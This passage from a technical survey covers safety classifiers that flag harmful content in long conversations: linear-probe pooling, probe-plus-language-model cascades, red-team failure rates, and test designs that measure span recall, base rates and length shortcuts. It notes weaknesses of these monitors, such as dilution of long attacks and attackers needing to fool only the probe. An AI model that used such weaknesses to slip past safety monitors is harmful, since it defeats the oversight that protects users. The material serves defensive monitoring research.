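The cumulative maximum reflects how the monitor works, since the system cannot take back a decision to stop a response. But it sends the training signal through only the highest-scoring token, as max pooling does, and this can make training unstable. They therefore mixed the two:

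pₜ = (1 − ω)σ(zₜ) + ω max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)).

The constant ω starts at 0, when every token supplies a training signal, and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced this method with two others for training linear probes. They first averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one misleading token could not trigger an alarm:

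z̄ₜ = (zₜ₋₁₅ + … + zₜ) / 16.

They then weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the probe considered the text there:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(Y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ).

Here Y is the label of the exchange, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. This method averages losses, whereas the softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues uses similar weights to average token scores.

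Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −3 and +3 at three positions, the first two of which are harmless. The losses are 3.05, 3.05 and 0.05. Training on their plain average, 2.05, would push up the scores of the two harmless positions. The softmax gives the last position 99.5% of the weight, which reduces the loss to 0.06 and barely affects the scores of the first two. In a safe exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring position, where a false alarm would occur.

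A long exchange can still weaken this training signal. If 999 harmless positions scored −3 and the one harmful position scored +3, it would get only 29% of the weight, and training would again raise the scores of many harmless positions. The problem is smaller when the harmful passage covers many tokens. It affects only training, because the finished probe does not average its scores over the whole exchange.

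Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens and set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. The probe without smoothing or weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and the gradual mixture of 2025.

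Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from all layers of the model, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. An attack counted as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the response, so this figure does not show whether the probe reacted to the harmful words. The final probe was trained on whole exchanges labeled by another classifier, and labels from the original synthetic data gave similar results.

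In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe takes so little compute that a developer can run it on all traffic and use a language model only where the probe's score is inconclusive. In such a cascade, the probe's false alarms lead to extra computation instead of blocking users, so the developer can set a lower threshold.

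McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, sending 40% of the conversations matched the accuracy of sending all of them. This selection method suits their test sets, in which half the examples are high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking lies near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. In ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, the middle of the ranking consists of unremarkable safe conversations.

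Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead treated every prompt below a threshold as safe and passed the rest to a stronger classifier. The average cost is

C = C₁ + fC₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of safe prompts that reach the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the stronger classifier and passes on 5% of safe prompts, the total is 5.1%. Their best cascades cut costs by more than a factor of ten without significantly lowering accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the stronger classifier alone, because the probe filtered out prompts that would have caused false alarms.

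The cascade for Gemini uses two thresholds. It passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues imagine starting with every prompt going to the language model. Let A(j) be the change in error if the probe instead passes the j lowest-scoring prompts, and B(k) the change if it flags the k highest-scoring ones. The total change is

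A(j) + B(k),

and the system saves j + k calls. Because the two terms are independent, the search can keep handing prompts to the probe from whichever end adds less error per call saved.

The best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. It sends 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main results, but about 3% according to an appendix. The cost saving is clear, but the wide error bars leave the gain in accuracy uncertain.

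A cascade does not fix a poor pooling rule. If dilution gives a long attack a very low probe score, the system treats the attack as clearly safe and doesn't pass it to the language model. An attacker also needs to fool only the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used prompts from human testers who had attacked other classifiers, so the study does not show how well its own probes resist attacks designed to evade them.

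The system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has faced such attackers. A linear probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55z_probe + 0.45z_classifier.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the language model were more independent of each other than those of two language models, which helps explain why combining them works well. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% additional compute.

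Paid testers found one serious failure in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.009 per thousand for the exchange classifier without a probe. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce one failure or none almost half the time, so this is weak evidence that the new system protects better. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the new system's overhead was about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's.

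## How to test a detector of harm in long documents

A count of stopped attacks, like the one for Anthropic's probes, measures only how often a detector judges harmful exchanges correctly. It doesn't measure whether the detector found the harmful words, or whether it would do as well on an exchange ten times as long. A detector can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, so testers have to report each separately.

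### Whether the detector found the right span

Checking where a detector found harm requires span labels, at least in the test set. Two measures compare the flagged spans with the spans that annotators labelled harmful:

span recall = harmful spans flagged / all harmful spans,

span precision = harmful spans flagged / all spans flagged.

Suppose a conversation of 200 turns contains two threats and four replies of "please leave me alone", and three detectors all flag the conversation.

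| Detector | Turns it flags | Document verdict | Span recall | Span precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both threats | right | 100% | 100% |
| B | One threat and three replies | right | 50% | 25% |
| C | All four replies | right | 0% | 0% |

A test that scored only document verdicts would rate all three detectors equally. But detector C would miss a threat that nobody answered, and it would flag a customer who says the same words to a pushy salesperson.

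*On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) explains why mistakes on spans often leave the document's label unchanged. A detector that misses one harmful span still labels the document correctly if it catches another or wrongly flags a harmless one. In a safe document, though, a single false alarm makes the label wrong. A detector that never recognises harm but flags 1% of harmless turns at random would correctly label about 86% of 200-turn conversations that contain two threats. It would also wrongly flag about 87% of safe conversations of the same length, so document recall means little without the false-alarm rate on safe documents.

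A tester also needs to measure span precision along with span recall, because a detector that highlights an entire document has a span recall of 100%, while its precision is only the share of the document that is harmful. If the tester adds up the spans of all documents before dividing, a few very long documents can dominate the result, so it helps to also calculate both measures for each document and average them.

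### One harmful document in 10,000

Let π be the fraction of documents that are harmful, r the detector's recall on documents and f its false-alarm rate. The fraction of its flags that are correct is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a million transcripts contain 100 harmful ones. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of them and misses 10. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 safe transcripts, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. The table shows the work this creates if a moderator spends five minutes on each flag.

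| False-alarm rate | Harmful transcripts flagged | Safe transcripts flagged | Correct flags | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 16 hours |

Raising recall to 100% would barely help, because at a false-alarm rate of 1% the share of correct flags would still be only 1%.

Rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. The rate depends on the size of the bag. OpenAI found such signs in 0.07% of the users active in a given week. If a detector judged a week of each user's messages with the same recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, 5.9% of its flags would be correct. However, a low false-alarm rate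 can be harder to achieve on a week of messages because it is much longer than one message.

When moderators read only the highlighted passage, span errors (highlighting the wrong passage) can cause them to miss harm in transcripts the detector correctly flagged. If a detector flags 90 of 100 harmful transcripts but highlights the wrong passage in 30 of those 90, moderators may clear those 30, and the system as a whole would catch only 60 of the 100.

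A small test set cannot show that a detector's false-alarm rate is very low. If a detector flags none of 1,000 safe documents, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 3,000 false alarms per million safe documents. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 safe documents with no false alarms.

### Length and topic as shortcuts

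A detector can score well by responding to length if the harmful documents in a test are longer than the safe ones. This could have happened with the grooming chats that An and colleagues used. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an extreme case in the CoSafe dialogues, where the harmful conversations have three turns and the safe ones have one, so counting turns gives a perfect AUC of 1. On conversations of matched length, one version of the paper's detector had an AUC of 0.08, which means it usually gave a safe conversation a higher harm score than a harmful one. The paper recommends always reporting how well turn count alone would do.

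An ordinary held-out test does not reveal that a detector relies on document length, because the test documents have the same length imbalance between classes as the training documents. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model to recognise fake news in Urdu. The fake articles averaged 117 words and the genuine ones 35. On held-out articles from the same collection, the model had a macro-F1 of 92.9%. In a second collection, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, it classified 99.7% of the articles as fake, although half were genuine.

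When all articles were cut to 50 words before training, the score on the first collection fell only to 92.2%. The first 50 words therefore contain other clues, and the cut probably left some difference in length, since the average genuine article was shorter than 50 words. Length may not explain the whole failure, because the two collections also cover different subjects, with more politics in the first and more sport and film in the second.

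Matching length alone is not enough. In an English collection that Haroon also tested, fake and genuine articles had similar lengths, but all the genuine ones came from Reuters. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored perfectly on it. A language model trained on this collection was right only about half the time on a different one.

Each harmful test document should have a safe counterpart from the same platform, on the same topic and of about the same length. If the matching worked, turn count alone should have an AUC near 0.5, and so should a simple word-frequency classifier after the tester deletes the harmful spans. If the word-frequency classifier does much better, the remaining text predicts the label. Matching can also remove a real signal, such as length if grooming usually takes many messages, so results on unmatched documents are worth reporting too.

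Even with matched documents, one average over all lengths can hide large differences. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied detectors of AI-written text that average a score over tokens. Averages vary more in short texts, so if the typical score stays the same, a threshold set for a false-alarm rate α at length n₀ gives a rate at length n of

α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the threshold in standard deviations above the average at length n₀. A rate of 1% becomes 5% at half the length and 12% at a quarter. A harm probe that averages token scores could therefore raise more false alarms on short texts, whereas max pooling raises more on long ones.

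A detector's false-alarm rate can change when its threshold is applied to passages of a different length. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200-token passages, then applied them to 10-token passages. The rate rose to 29.4% for one detector and fell to 1.0% for another, whose typical score changed with length. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average rate back to 5%. But at 50 tokens, one detector's threshold still flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages, so a test should also measure false alarms separately for each type of text.

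Garg and colleagues divided harmful and safe responses separately into five groups by length, then reported recall for the harmful groups and false-alarm rates for the safe ones. Their detector had higher recall than its competitor in 24 of 30 comparisons, and its false-alarm rate was lower in 11 and equal in 11. Because they divided the two classes separately, the longest harmful group may not match the longest safe group in length. Using the same fixed ranges for both classes, such as 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, would make recall and false-alarm rates directly comparable at each length.

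### Inserted passages

Inserting a harmful passage into harmless text lets the tester control exactly the length, the position of the passage and the share of the text that is harmful. The tester also knows where the passage is, so no one has to label the span by hand. Ghorbanpour and Fraser built their lists this way because no existing collection of long documents varied these factors independently. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences so that a few unusual ones would not skew the results.

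Test documents made by inserting harmful passages into safe text lack the structure of natural discourse. In a real conversation, people respond to a threat, and earlier messages may lead up to it. An inserted threat lacks this context, which a whole-text model could use as evidence. The insertion can also make the task too easy, since a detector could learn to find the sentence that doesn't belong. Inserting harmless passages into the safe documents in the same way, as Chen and colleagues do in their guardrail benchmark, helps to prevent this.

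### Stories with trigger warnings

The largest natural test data come from fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters. Authors on the website Archive of Our Own often tag their stories with warnings about distressing content. For *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) collected 7.9 million works and selected 1.09 million for experiments. Half of the selected works have more than about 3,000 words, and a tenth have more than 21,000.

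Authors choose their own wording for tags, so the researchers translated the tags into 36 standard warnings. They labelled the 2,000 most common tags by hand, which covered 52% of all uses, and used links between related tags to label many others. The automatic labels agreed with hand labels about 95% of the time. This figure measures only the translation of tags, not how often authors forgot a warning or disagreed about what needed one.

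The best of four models, which used word frequencies, had a micro-F1 of 52% and a macro-F1 of 30%. It found only 40% of the warnings. A neural model that could process only the first 512 tokens did better than the word-frequency model on works shorter than 512 tokens, but the word-frequency model scored about 15 points higher on works of more than 16,000 tokens.

PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, used a smaller collection from the same website for *Trigger Detection 2023*. The stories are between 50 and 6,000 words long, and the task uses 32 warnings. Bevendorff (2023) counts 341,246 stories, with a median length of about 2,100 words. Of the six entries, the one by Sahin and colleagues had the highest macro-F1, at 35.2%, which MIL-BERT later narrowly beat. The entry by Su and colleagues had the highest micro-F1, at 75%, and a macro-F1 within 0.2 points of Sahin's.

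The entry by Su and colleagues used only the first and last 505 words of each story, which leaves out half the text of a story of median length. The entry's success suggests that a model can predict many of the warnings from a story's general character, without finding the passages that prompted them. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find one harmful passage in a long document. The pornography warning is also about ten times as common as any other, so it strongly affects micro-F1.

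Both collections leave out stories without warnings, so a tester cannot use them to measure how often a detector would flag an entirely harmless story. The tester can still measure false alarms for one warning, such as racism, on stories that carry only other warnings.

*If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024) added span labels to part of the larger corpus. Three annotators judged each of 4,135 five-sentence passages for one of eight warnings. Their agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. At least one annotator wanted a warning on 46% of the passages, at least two on 23%, and all three on 9%. A detector's span precision could therefore depend heavily on how many votes a positive label requires. The researchers also took only one passage from each story they searched, so these labels cannot be used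 to test whether a detector finds all the harmful passages in a story.

### Long conversations with labelled messages

Natural chatbot conversations have become available more recently. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million from 2023, with a label on every message. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports 777,453 conversations and 1,498,473 user messages in the English part, or about two user messages per conversation, which is too few to test dilution. The labels also came from an automatic moderation tool, so a test would partly measure agreement with that tool.

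Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much longer records. Their 19 participants had reported psychological harm from chatbots and supplied 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 each. A language model was given each message, with the three before it as context, and checked it for up to 28 features, such as delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. On 560 messages that people also labelled, the model's agreement with them beyond chance was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the people.

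These labels make it possible to measure span recall in very long natural records. But the evidence is often not sparse, as 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. Messages expressing suicidal thoughts were much rarer (69 confirmed) and would make a harder test. There are no comparable records from unharmed users, so a tester would need to collect matching safe ones to measure false alarms. None of these collections combines long natural conversations, human labels on every message and safe conversations of the same length.

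### A test plan

Until such a collection exists, a developer can combine controlled tests, which change one factor at a time, with a smaller set of natural conversations.

| Factor | Test | Approach it could count against |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Put one threat in conversations of 20, 200 and 2,000 turns, and include safe conversations of the same lengths | Attention pooling or whole-text judgement, if misses rise with length; highest span score, if false alarms do |
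| Position | Move the threat between the beginning, middle and end | Whole-text judgement |
| Number of harmful spans | Compare one threat, one mild insult and ten mild insults | Highest span score, which cannot count the insults |
| Dependence on context | Put the same messages in a harmful order and a safe order; add a true attribution to a quoted threat | Highest span score and attention pooling, if they read each message separately |

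In the context test, a detector that reads each message separately and ignores order must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the reordered pairs, so a higher AUC shows that a detector uses order. The harmless-phrase test described earlier would show whether a detector with attention pooling has learned to treat a common disclaimer as proof of safety.

With 200 harmful conversations in each setting, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Measuring the false alarm rate takes many more documents, perhaps 10,000 safe conversations at each length. The developer should choose the threshold on a separate set of safe conversations and keep it fixed, then report document recall, false alarms, span recall and span precision for each length.

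For the natural set, three people could label every turn in a few hundred long conversations, half of them safe and matched to the harmful ones in topic and length. Keeping each person's votes would show whether the detector's errors fall on clear threats or on turns the annotators disagreed about. If a detector does well on inserted threats but poorly on these conversations, the developer should give more weight to the conversations, because what users write will not resemble the inserted threats.
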